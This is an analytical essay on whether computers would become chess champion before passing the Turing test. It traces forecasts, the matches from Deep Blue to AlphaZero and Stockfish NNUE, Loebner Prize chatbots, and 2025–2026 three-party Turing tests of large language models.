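Ray Kurzweil forecast dates for both milestones in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990). He was an American inventor who had worked on reading machines and speech recognition. The *Chronology* at the end of his book continues into the future. Its entry for 2000 reads "The world chess champion is a computer," and its last entry has a computer passing the Turing test between 2020 and 2070. Taken literally, these dates put chess first by 20 to 70 years.

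The chapter on the test makes the gap less clear. Kurzweil, in *Passing the Turing Test*, doubted that the test would fall on a single day and described four levels of success:

1. Programs arguably match people in narrow areas, such as diagnosing illness, composing music or playing chess.
2. Programs clearly match or exceed people in many such areas, and people rely on them.
3. A single system arguably passes the full Turing test, but critics dispute the method.
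4. No reasonable person who knows the field doubts that computers can pass.

Kurzweil thought computers had reached the first level by 1990 and would reach the second around the end of the century. He expected reports of computers reaching the third in the decade after 2000, followed by several decades of controversy. He placed only the fourth in 2020–2070. If a disputed pass counts, his forecasts for the two milestones were no more than about ten years apart.

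Kurzweil thought the technology of 1990 was already close to passing the test with naive judges and short conversations. He also wrote an imagined news story about a machine passing. In it, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, complains that the judge didn't know the field and had too little time, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus demands to be the judge himself. *Machine Intelligence* (Kurzweil, 1991), a magazine column, retold the story as history. A program called TIM passes some time after 2005, but the experts reject the claim. A new version in 2020 satisfies Minsky but not Dreyfus.

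Kurzweil's chess date was three years late. His date for the Turing test is harder to score. The disputed 2025 claim of a pass falls inside his range, but it fits his third level, not his fourth, and a 50-year range is too wide for a correct forecast to show much accuracy. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* finds that people disagree about how to score his predictions generally. He later made a prediction that is easier to judge, betting that a computer would pass by 2029, as AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* notes.

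He did get the order right on the usual reading, because his levels put chess among the narrow abilities, along with diagnosis and composing. A program could therefore master it long before any machine passed the full test.

### A question nobody seems to have asked

No survey, bet or market from these years appears to have directly addressed whether a computer would become world chess champion before a machine passed the Turing test. Kurzweil's order has to be inferred from his separate dates for the two events.

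By the end of the period, the Foresight Exchange offered a way to estimate the probability of the order. In this online betting game, players traded claims about the future, and the price of a claim gave their estimate of its probability. In August 1997, Finney reported in *Computers and games* a price of about 60% for the claim that a computer would become Go champion before 2020. That claim was about a date, but one that traders added in 2000 was closer to a question of order. It was that the first intelligence in a computer would be an upload, a copy made from the structure of a particular brain. Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) gives the odds as 52% to 55%. A similar claim that a computer would become world chess champion before a machine passed the Turing test would have been easy to write in 1990.

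### From two dates to an order

A forecaster can work out the probability that one event will come before the other from two sets of dates. The percentages below are invented for illustration but meant to be believable for someone in about 1990.

| | By 2000 | 2001–2020 | 2021–2050 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer beats the champion | 50% | 35% | 10% | 5% |
| Machine passes the test | 5% | 20% | 40% | 35% |

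Suppose first that the two dates are independent, so that learning one would tell the forecaster nothing about the other. For each period, multiply the chance that chess falls in it by the chance that the test falls in a later one, then add the results:

0.50 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.7725

Chess comes in an earlier period with a probability of about 77%. The same sum with the roles exchanged gives the test 7.5%:

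0.05 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.075

In the remaining 15% or so, both milestones fall in the same period. Shorter periods would show which came first in some of those cases, but not where neither is ever reached.

Changing the dates changes the probabilities, but chess is still much more likely to come first. If the forecaster agrees with Hyatt's revised view and changes the chess row to 20%, 40%, 25% and 15%, the probability that chess comes in an earlier period than the test falls from 77% to 58%. The probability that the test comes in an earlier period rises to 18%.

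### If champion chess needed general intelligence

The forecaster also has to judge how likely it is that only a generally intelligent program could beat the champion. Kasparov made a version of this claim in an interview reprinted in Chess History's *Chess and Computers*. He said that no machine would ever beat him because no program would surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination. He asked whether anyone could picture a machine writing a novel or conducting the interview. He evidently thought of champion chess and conversation as parts of the same ability. After Deep Blue defeated him, he wrote that it was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is.

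Suppose the forecaster gives this claim a probability of 50%, and that if it is true, chess cannot come first. The 77% then applies only to the half of the cases in which the claim is false:

0.5 × 0.7725 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.386

The probability that chess comes first drops to about 39%. It is below 50% whenever the forecaster gives the claim more than a 35% chance. In this example, doubt about whether the milestones are connected changes the probability more than moving the forecast date for chess a decade or two later.

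Setting the second term to zero is a simplification, since a generally intelligent program might beat the champion shortly before another one learned to pass for human. A less obvious problem is that the claim also changes the dates. The table gives an 85% chance that a computer is champion by 2020 and a 25% chance that a machine has passed the test by then. Even if every case in which a machine has passed by 2020 is also one in which a computer is champion, there is still a 60% chance that only the chess event has happened. With those dates, the probability that chess comes first is therefore at least 60%, however closely the two events are connected.

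The forecaster can therefore reach 39% only by treating the table's dates as those that hold if the claim is false. If the claim is true, the chance of a computer champion by 2000 can be no higher than the chance of a machine passing the test by then, which is 5%. Averaging the two cases lowers the overall chance of a computer champion by 2000 from 50% to at most 27.5%. Anyone confident of an early chess date was in effect already treating the claim as unlikely.

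The 1989 survey asked only for a year, so it did not record the reasons behind each date, which affect the order an expert would expect. Hyatt based his later date on the need for chess knowledge, which a programmer could add without teaching the program to talk, so it gave little reason to expect a machine to pass the Turing test first. An expert who gave the same date because chess needed general intelligence would have had a strong reason to expect that order. In *The intelligent gamer*, Levy (1984) took a position in between, writing that a program able to outthink a strong player would bring people further along the road to an artificial intellect, which suggests that chess would come first.

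By 1990 there was some evidence against the claim, since Deep Thought had beaten the grandmaster Bent Larsen and could do nothing but play chess. Suppose the forecaster thinks such a result had a 30% chance if the claim was true and a 90% chance if it was false. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the claim falls from 50% to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.45), or 25%, and the probability that chess comes first rises from 39% to 58%. A believer could answer that beating Larsen is much easier than beating Kasparov and that intelligence matters only in the last few hundred rating points. The forecaster has already allowed for that answer in choosing 30%, and someone who found it more convincing would choose a higher figure and revise both probabilities less.

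### Faster hardware as a shared cause

Two milestones can also be connected because the same thing, such as faster computers, helps both. Both are likely to come early if hardware improves quickly and late if it improves slowly.

The invented figures below illustrate the effect, assuming fast and slow hardware progress are equally likely. They average to the same dates as before.

| | By 2000 | 2001–2020 | 2021–2050 | Later or never |
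|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, fast hardware | 80% | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| Chess, slow hardware | 20% | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| Test, fast hardware | 9% | 32% | 44% | 15% |
| Test, slow hardware | 1% | 8% | 36% | 55% |

Within each case the two dates are independent, so the earlier method still works. The probability that chess comes in an earlier period than the Turing test is 82% if hardware is fast and 79% if it is slow. The average is about 80%, slightly above the original 77%, while the probability that the test is passed first falls from 7.5% to about 5%. For the test to be passed first, chess usually has to come unusually late and the test unusually early, which is less likely when the same cause moves both dates in the same direction.

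Faster hardware and the need for general intelligence both make the two dates positively correlated, but they have opposite effects on the chance that chess comes first. To estimate that chance, a forecaster also needs to know why the dates are correlated.

Faster hardware probably helped computer chess more than it helped machines approach the Turing test in these years. A chess programmer could use a faster machine to search more deeply and could estimate the gain in rating points. Kurzweil thought an undisputed pass of the Turing test would need an advanced understanding of language, vast stores of common-sense knowledge and subtle methods of decision, and in 1990 nobody could estimate how much faster processors would improve any of these.

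## 1991 to 2022: chess engines surpass every player while chatbots fail the test

Deep Blue's win in 1997 met the match reading of "champion", but it did not show that a computer could outplay every human. Levy, who placed the machine only among the world's top four, doubted there would be another match unless the world title was at stake. IBM retired Deep Blue, but by 2006 other programs had surpassed every human player. Conversation programs improved far more slowly. Between 1991 and 2019, no entrant in the best-known Turing test contest fooled half of its judges.

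### The matches that removed the doubt

Vladimir Kramnik beat Kasparov in a match in 2000, and in October 2002, as world champion, he played the program Deep Fritz over eight games in Bahrain. He had better conditions than Kasparov had in 1997. The grandmaster John Nunn recalls in ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005) that Kramnik insisted on getting a copy of the program several months before the match.

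The preparation worked at first. As ChessBase's *Fritz Defends to Draw Game 8 and the Match!* (2002) describes, Kramnik aimed for simplified positions, which the program played badly, and scored 2½ points from the first three games. After two rest days, the Fritz team chose openings that kept the queens on the board. Kramnik blundered in the fifth game, and in the sixth he resigned a position he could have defended, as Kasparov had done in 1997. The match ended 4–4, with two wins each.

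In June 2005 Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, lost 5½–½ in London to Hydra, a machine with special chess hardware. His one draw came from an essentially lost position. A 92% score implies a lead of more than 400 rating points, which would put Hydra well above 3000. The statistician Jeff Sonas objected that the usual calculation ignores the number of games, so 5½ out of 6 gives the same rating as 55 out of 60. Allowing for the small sample, he estimated Hydra's strength at about 2850 from this match alone. The same method gave 2806 for Deep Blue's performance in 1997.

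The chess writer Mig Greengard thought Adams had prepared too little for the result to show how strong Hydra was. Hydra had also done badly in a tournament against people who used chess programs on laptops. But Greengard noticed that Adams had repeatedly lost without blundering, in quiet positions that grandmasters used to hold, which was relatively new. Nunn was more impressed by an event in Bilbao the year before, where Fritz scored 3½ out of 4 against three top grandmasters while running on an ordinary laptop.

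Kramnik played a newer version, Deep Fritz 10, in Bonn in November and December 2006. This time he could look at the program's opening book during the game, with its statistics for each move, until the program left the book, according to ChessBase. He still lost 4–2, as FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006) records, and did not win a game. He overlooked a mate in one in the second game, but he would have lost the match 3½–2½ even if he had drawn that game. The Washington Times (2006) noted that Fritz also excelled in the quiet manoeuvring positions that Kramnik kept seeking. Müller (2020), in *Historical riddle*, calls the match the last big one between a human and a machine.

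If the milestone is being stronger than every human, computers reached it between 1997 and 2006, and the later years are the safer choice. By this stricter standard, the 1989 survey's mean answer of 2005 was about right.

### How AlphaZero learned chess

Deep Blue and the leading engines of the next twenty years used alpha-beta search and scored positions by features people had chosen. AlphaZero, a program from the artificial intelligence company DeepMind, did neither. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess from the rules alone.

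AlphaZero's neural network takes a chess position and produces a probability for each possible move and a value, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program uses both in a Monte Carlo tree search, which follows one line of play after another from the current position. At each step, the search favours moves that have a high probability, have led to good values so far, and have not been tried often. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program includes that estimate in the average for every move along the line. After many such lines, the search has tried the best moves most often, and the program chooses its move according to how often each one was tried.

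To train the network, AlphaZero plays against itself, starting with random moves. After each game it adjusts the network to reduce this quantity for the positions that occurred:

(z − v)² − (π₁ log p₁ + π₂ log p₂ + …) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result (+1, 0 or −1), p₁ is the probability the network gave the first move, and π₁ is the share of the search that went to that move. The last term keeps the network's internal weights, θ, from growing too large. Suppose the network gave a position a value v of 0.2 and the player then won. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and it shrinks as v moves towards 1. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% but 60% of the search's visits went to it, the second part shrinks as the network raises that 10% towards 60%. The network therefore learns to predict immediately what the search had to work out, and the next search starts from better predictions.

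AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games. It overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, after four hours. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a second, larger match.

| | 2017 report | 2018 report |
|---|---|---|
| Games against Stockfish | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero won | 28 | 155 |
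| Drawn | 72 | 839 |
| AlphaZero lost | 0 | 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57% |
| Implied rating lead | 100 points | 52 points |
| Positions per second, AlphaZero | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Positions per second, Stockfish | 70 million | 60 million |

Critics objected to the conditions of the first match. Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for stored positions, and a fixed minute per move prevented it from spending longer on critical positions. The Chess Programming Wiki also mentions a possible hardware advantage for AlphaZero. In the second match, Stockfish ran on hardware like that of the engine championship and managed its own time, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero's lead was smaller but clear. McGourty (2018) reports in *AlphaZero really is that good* that AlphaZero won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

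AlphaZero changed two conclusions that people had drawn from Deep Blue. IBM's team had needed grandmasters to supply chess knowledge, and Hyatt couldn't write down his rule for judging isolated passed pawns, but a network that learns from results doesn't need anyone to state such a rule. AlphaZero also brought back selective search. It examined about a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish, though still far more than a grandmaster does, and Silver and colleagues compared this selectivity to Shannon's proposal of 1950.

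The program's method also worked for Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and none of the networks could hold a conversation. The program therefore did not revive the idea that champion chess needs general intelligence.

### A small network in an ordinary engine

AlphaZero ran on special processors, but Stockfish got much of the benefit of a neural network on ordinary ones by combining a small network with alpha-beta search. The method, NNUE (for "efficiently updatable neural network"), came from shogi. *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network replaces the handcrafted evaluation function. Stockfish's developers trained the network on the engine's own scores for millions of positions after a moderately deep search, so it learned to estimate those scores without searching.

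An alpha-beta engine scores tens of millions of positions a second, so evaluation has to be fast. An ordinary move changes only two squares, so the program updates the few of the network's first calculations that change and keeps the rest. Even so, the new version searched only about half as fast as the old one, according to Sam Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. It was still stronger, because its better scores more than made up for the lost speed.

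In an early test of 60,000 games, with ten seconds a side plus a tenth of a second per move, adding the network raised Stockfish's rating by more than 80 points. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports a gain of about 130 points for the first official release that included it. Stockfish's developers later rated version 14 at least 400 points above version 7, a top engine of 2016, and calculated an average gain of about 80 points a year. If these figures are comparable, the first network release contributed up to a third of the five-year gain, and the rest came from better networks and other improvements.

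### What an engine rating of 4000 means

Jonathan Schaeffer, writing for ChessBase half a century after the first American computer championship, says that program ratings rose from about 1400 in 1970 to almost 4000. Regan notes that Magnus Carlsen, the human world champion, reached a then-record 2882 in May 2014. If both ratings were on the same scale, Carlsen's expected score against the engine would be 0.16%, or about one draw in 300 games.

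Engine and human ratings are on different scales because engines now play almost only each other. To connect the two, someone has to rate at least one engine from games against people, and most serious games of that kind date from the Bonn match or earlier. Every later engine is then rated through a chain of games against other engines, and the errors add up along the chain.

The size of the gaps also depends on playing conditions. A lead measured in ten-second games may shrink when both engines have hours to think. Draws also reduce the lead. In the 2018 match, AlphaZero won 26 games for each one it lost, but 84% of the games were drawn, so its lead was only 52 points. The gap between the same two engines might be larger or smaller against a human, who makes more mistakes, but no one has played enough games to find out.

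Levy had suggested a more direct comparison after Hydra's victory. The human would start with an extra pawn, and later with two, and organisers would adjust the thinking time until the games were even. The handicap would then measure the machine's lead in games against people, which a rating near 4000 does not, although it was clear after Bonn that machines were stronger.

### The Loebner Prize

The Loebner Prize gave conversation programs an annual contest, as the computer championships had done for chess programs. Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of roll-up plastic dance floors, sponsored it, and the first contest took place at the Boston Computer Museum in November 1991. The best program each year won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. No program ever won the silver or gold medal. According to Temtsin and colleagues, the silver medal and $25,000 would go to any program that fooled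 half of the judges in a three-party test. The gold medal, worth $100,000, required a version of the test in which the machine also had a robot body.

In the early years each contestant, human or machine, had to choose a single topic, but later contests allowed any subject. *Mind vs. Machine* (Christian, 2011) describes the 2009 contest in Brighton, where Christian was one of the human contestants. Each of four judges typed with one contestant and then another, for five minutes each, and had ten minutes to decide which was human.

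Successful programs relied on controlling the conversation. Joseph Weintraub won in 1991 with PC Therapist III, whose chosen topic was "whimsical conversation". This let it change the subject at random, make stale jokes and insert fake typing errors, and one judge found it "weird and funny, in a normal sort of way". Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a human expert on Shakespeare, for a computer because she knew too much.

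Another trick was to use up the time. In 1996 a program asked the judge for a joke. When the judge refused, it told two of its own, and the exchange took three minutes. The organisers later introduced software that showed each keystroke as it happened, which let judges interrupt and exposed how stiffly the programs took turns. Christian counted how often the typing switched sides in two conversations with the same judge in 2009. It switched 33 times when the judge talked to the program Cleverbot and 492 times when the judge talked to Christian.

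Richard Wallace, whose program ALICE won the Loebner Prize three times, observed that in much casual conversation each reply depends only on the previous remark. Trading insults also requires no memory of earlier remarks. In 1989 a student's program called MGonz, which replied with insults when it had no other response, kept a stranger arguing online for almost an hour and a half. The exchange was not a Turing test, because the stranger had no reason to suspect a machine.

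The contest came closest to Turing's 30% figure in 2008, when the program Elbot fooled three of the 12 judges, or 25%. A fourth would have brought it to 33%. With only 12 judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 53%, so Elbot's true success rate may have been much lower or higher than 25%. In 2009 the human contestants won every comparison. Christian, who had prepared for months, suggests that people can raise the standard when they try. That may be right, but the 2009 contest had different programs and only four judges, all different from those in 2008, so chance could explain much of the change.

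In 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the winner was Catherine, a program from a team led by David Levy, the chess player who had spent years betting against chess programs. One judge talked happily with it about the Clintons and the Whitewater affair, a political scandal it was equipped to discuss. Before leaving, the judge asked whether Catherine needed some water. The program replied "OK, yes on balance" and suggested moving on to "something more down to earth!" Levy won again in 2009 with another program, although it fooled no judges.

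### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading organised a test in London to mark the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. The organisers announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed because it had convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute three-party conversations.

The announcement treated Turing's forecast for about the year 2000 as a pass mark, which Temtsin and colleagues call a misreading. A 33% win rate is below the 50% that guessing would give, so the judges could usually tell the program from the person. It is also well below the silver medal standard of the Loebner Prize. The result is better as evidence for the forecast itself, but it came 14 years late and the sample was small, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 51% that includes rates below 30%.

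The program's character made its task easier. Eugene was supposed to be a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused odd English and gaps in knowledge, much as the roles of ELIZA and PARRY had excused their mistakes. Turing did not limit whom the machine could pretend to be, but success in this role is little evidence of how the program would do in a harder one.

If the 30% mark counts as passing, a machine passed the Turing test in 2014. Chess still came first, by 17 years if beating the world champion in a match is enough and by at least seven if the computer must be stronger than every human. The Turing test would come first only if the computer had to hold the official title.

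### Why conversation took longer

AlphaZero could learn from billions of positions because the rules of chess determine who has won. When a chatbot trains by talking to a copy of itself, no rule determines which of them sounds more human, and neither copy can judge this unless it already has the ability that the training is supposed to produce.

Human judges can show whether a chatbot has improved, but slowly. If a change raised Elbot's success rate from 25% to 30%, its designer would need about 1,250 verdicts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. At 12 verdicts a year, collecting them would take about a century per version. By comparison, Stockfish's developers ran 60,000 games to test one new evaluation function.

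Chatbots could not search through possible replies the way chess engines search through moves. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, while a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ strings of five words. Nobody had rules for picking out the sensible strings or a way to score the conversations they led to, so designers wrote replies in advance. Christian found that most programs in 2009 still used ELIZA's basic method.

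A chess position also contains everything a player needs to know about it, but the answer to a question about water may depend on what people drink, how long the judge has been talking and what a polite visitor would say. Catherine's designers could prepare for Whitewater, but not for every remark a judge might make while saying goodbye.

The interrogator has more control than a chess opponent, too. Kramnik found the positions that Deep Fritz played badly, and its team responded by choosing openings that avoided them. A chatbot can't keep an interrogator away from a weak subject. It can only evade the question, and repeated evasion is suspicious. Christian noticed that some judges at the Loebner Prize made small talk and others used word problems, spatial puzzles and deliberate misspellings. The contest had encouraged the small talk, which programmers could largely anticipate, so the scores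 of its best programs probably overstated their ability.

Money and effort may explain some of the gap between chess engines and chatbots. Kramnik earned $800,000 for drawing his match in Bahrain, while the usual prize for the best chatbot was $3,000. But chess programmers had a way to score play from the start, and more money would not have given chatbot developers a similar way to score replies.

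### What is easy for people

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, offered a broader explanation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at board games such as draughts, yet could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that natural selection had refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it feels hard because humans are not very good at it.

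If Moravec is right, the prestige of chess among humans was a poor guide to how hard it would be for a machine. Kasparov had assumed the opposite when he grouped champion chess with writing a novel. Christian similarly notes that computers could compose plausible preludes in the style of Bach before they could make plausible small talk.

The evolutionary explanation fits conversation less well than walking or sight. Human language is far younger than either, so natural selection has had much less time to refine it. Moravec's argument still applies if conversation depends on the older abilities, because a person who talks about a crowded train or a hot cup draws on sight and touch. In 1948, Turing had raised a similar point about learning languages.

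### French's argument about lived experience

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French claimed that only a machine that had experienced the world as humans do could pass the Turing test. He thought this made the test too strict, since a machine might be intelligent in its own way and fail merely because it had not lived a human life.

French relied on what he called subcognitive questions, which draw on associations people have formed without being aware of them. Some are about invented words, such as how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, or whether "Flugly" would suit a teddy bear better than a glamorous film star. Others are about how well one thing would serve as another, such as dry leaves as a hiding place or a grand piano as a wheelbarrow. No reference book contains the answers, but people who share a language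 and culture tend to give similar ones.

French's interrogator first asks a sample of people the questions and records their average ratings. During the test she asks both contestants the same questions and picks as human the one whose answers are closer to the averages. A single question proves little because individuals disagree, but over dozens of questions the machine's answers should diverge from the human pattern. French also proposed measuring how quickly contestants recognise a word such as "butter" after seeing a related one such as "bread". The rating questions fit Turing's rules, but the timing test is easier to dismiss because Turing's interrogator sees only typed answers and the machine can delay its replies.

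French's argument does not apply to chess, because an engine can beat the champion without having had a human childhood. Anyone who accepted his view in 1990 therefore had good reason to expect chess to come first. The weak point is his premise that a machine could acquire the right associations only by living as people do. People also leave traces of their associations in what they write, and French had to assume that a machine could not recover enough of them from text.

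He therefore predicted that a machine without human experience would fail if the interrogator asked such questions, however well it handled ordinary conversation. To refute him, such a machine would have to match human ratings on a long series of new questions, asked by an interrogator who already knew people's answers, rather than just score well in five minutes of small talk.

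## 2023 to 2026: language models take the Turing test

Designers of the early chatbots had to write replies in advance, but large language models learn to converse from existing text. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* explains that these neural networks learn to predict the next word. During training, the network gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the training program adjusts the network to make the word a person wrote more probable. The usual measure of error is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave that word. If a text reads "the cup was too hot to hold", the error for "hold" is 2.3 if the network gave it a probability of 10%, and 0.7 if it gave it 50%. Any page of text shows which word came next, so the network has an enormous number of examples to learn from. To reply, it treats the conversation so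 far as the start of a text and adds probable words one at a time.

Developers then train the model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it a polite and thorough assistant. This is a handicap in a Turing test because most people don't chat like that.

### Jones and Bergen's three-party tests

In March 2025 Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, made the first strong claim that a machine had passed the three-party test. A machine passes this test if it wins at least half of its games. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported two experiments with a five-minute limit. The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), followed in May 2026 and added an experiment with a longer limit.

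Earlier studies had used an easier format with a single contestant. In one, people accepted OpenAI's GPT-4 as human 54% of the time and the later GPT-4o 77%. That format has no 50% baseline, so these figures can't be compared with three-party win rates.

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator typed to a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen and could stop early. No message could exceed 300 characters, and the machine paused briefly before each reply so its speed would not give it away. The median conversation had eight messages, so a typical interrogator read about four replies from each witness before choosing.

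The main contestants were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B. Both played some games with a persona prompt, an instruction to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. In other games they had only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Both prompts also included the rules, recent news and details that the human players would know, such as their pay or course timetable. GPT-4o, without a persona, and ELIZA, the keyword program from the 1960s, served as weaker opponents.

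| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMA with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMA without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
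| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 185 of its 254 games. The 95% confidence interval is about 67% to 78% if the games are independent, so chance is not a plausible explanation. LLaMA's overall 56% is harder to interpret because it combines a clear win over the Prolific workers with a slight loss to the undergraduates. The undergraduates had more in common with each other, could ask about campus life, and asked more questions about logic and mathematics. Even so, they chose GPT-4.5 as the human over their fellow students in more than two-thirds of its games.

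Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. This rule is lenient when there are few games. GPT-4.5 without a persona won only 32 of its 76 games in the Prolific group, yet that was not significantly below 50%. ELIZA's low scores partly address this problem, since they show that interrogators were not simply guessing. The result for GPT-4.5 with a persona does not depend on this leniency, because its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups.

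A 73% win rate is odd in a test of whether people can tell two things apart, because an interrogator who reversed every verdict about this version of GPT-4.5 would have been right 73% of the time. People evidently noticed a difference between the machine and the humans but took it as a sign that the machine was human. Jones and Bergen reply that one of two real people might also seem more human than the other. Turing asked how often the interrogator decides wrongly, and 73% is a pass by that measure.

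### Whether five minutes was too short

In the longer experiment, 205 new Prolific workers played 396 games, each lasting exactly 15 minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, using the same persona prompt. Both GPT-5 and LLaMA passed the test. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (95% interval for the win rate: roughly 51% to 67%), and LLaMA won 84 of 151.

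The extra time may still have helped interrogators. Only LLaMA and ELIZA faced Prolific workers at both lengths. LLaMA's win rate fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Neither drop is statistically reliable by itself, and the two experiments used different people, but both drops are in the expected direction. If LLaMA's win rate kept falling by several points each time conversations got longer, it would be below 50% well before an hour, but the data can't show whether that would happen.

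In the 15-minute games, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate than those who exchanged fewer. The content of their questions probably mattered more than the number, and many interrogators asked very few difficult questions.

### Stricter rules and an older model

Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result with a test closer to Turing's description. They ran it in person, with no time limit, and included man-woman games for comparison. The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model.

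Interrogators identified the machine in 36 of 37 games, but they were right in only 16 of the 37 man-woman games. (One sentence in the August 2026 version of the paper assigns these figures to the wrong games.) GPT-4-Turbo's win rate was 3%, with a 95% interval extending to about 14%. It failed by every proposed pass mark, including the lenient 30%.

Time alone cannot explain the gap between this result and Jones and Bergen's. The games against GPT-4-Turbo averaged about 14 minutes, almost as long as those that GPT-5 won more often than not.

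The model and its prompt probably explain much of the difference in results. GPT-4-Turbo is older than any of the language models Jones and Bergen tested, and they note that other three-party tests of older models also had detection rates above 90%. In their own tests, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games with one prompt and 73% with another, so a failure with one prompt is weak evidence about what a model could do with a better one.

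But the setting may have mattered too. The nearest comparison in Jones and Bergen's data is GPT-4o without a persona, which won 21% of its games, far more than 3% and unlikely to be a chance difference. GPT-4o was a newer model, though it did no better than ELIZA. People who come to a laboratory and can take as long as they like may try harder than people playing eight quick rounds online.

The experiment by Temtsin and colleagues gives good reason to doubt that language models in general had passed by 2023. It does not refute the claim for GPT-4.5, which nobody has tested under the same rules. Jones and Bergen did not run a man-woman game, so their results cannot show whether a machine meets the standard in Copeland's reading of Turing's paper. The men's 57% success rate in the Temtsin experiment cannot serve as the missing baseline, because it came from different interrogators under different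 conditions.

### A test in Finnish

A third experiment used a newer model and had no time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish in May 2026. They predicted that it would fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish is very different from the formal written language.

Each of the 36 participants played judge and witness at once. A judge's question went to another participant and to the model, and both answers appeared together. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. Games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions on average.

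Seventeen final verdicts were correct and 16 were incorrect. The other three counted as undecided because the judges rated their own choice as uncertain. Segersven and Henttonen score this with an identification ratio:

(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided) = (17 − 16)/36 ≈ 0.03

A ratio of 1 means that every judge was right, and 0 is what chance would produce. Under the criterion set beforehand, the model passed because the ratio did not differ significantly from 0.

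With only 36 games, this condition is very easy to meet. Each verdict counts as +1, −1 or 0, and the standard deviation of these scores was 0.97, so the standard error is 0.97/√36, or about 0.16. The 95% confidence interval for the mean score runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. If an undecided verdict counts as half right, that corresponds to an accuracy between 35% and 68%, so the judges may have been able to pick out the human about two times in three.

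If the judges' real accuracy was 60%, an experiment of this size would fail to detect the difference from chance nearly four times in five, and the result would count as a pass. Segersven and Henttonen would have needed about 180 games to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Their result is good evidence that ChatGPT 5.2 did far better in Finnish than GPT-4-Turbo did in the Temtsin experiment, but not that judges were unable to tell it from a person.

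Their record of how judges decided is more informative. In 23 of the 178 question rounds, judges explicitly took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They were right in two of those rounds and wrong in 15, with six undecided. In one round, the judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. The model gave a vague, slangy answer with a missing comma, while the person suggested exercising earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge took the model for the human because of the slang and the missing comma.

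### Whether the persona prompt undermines the result

Critics can object that a researcher who writes the machine's character has done part of the machine's work. Jones and Bergen answer that every program depends on human instructions, as ELIZA did on its script, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. Both replies are fair, and Turing proposed only that a suitably programmed machine could play the game well, without requiring it to work out the role for itself.

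The researchers chose their persona after trying five prompts and seven models. They then tested the chosen combinations on new participants, with hypotheses they had registered beforehand, so lucky results in the first trial could not inflate the final figures.

The character makes the task easier. A shy young person who types short, slangy messages can avoid a question without seeming strange, much as Eugene Goostman's supposed age and nationality excused his mistakes. But the excuse is weaker here because many of the undergraduate interrogators were about the same age as the character and were comparing it with a real student. The human witnesses had no character to play, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also pretended to be an introverted 19-year-old.

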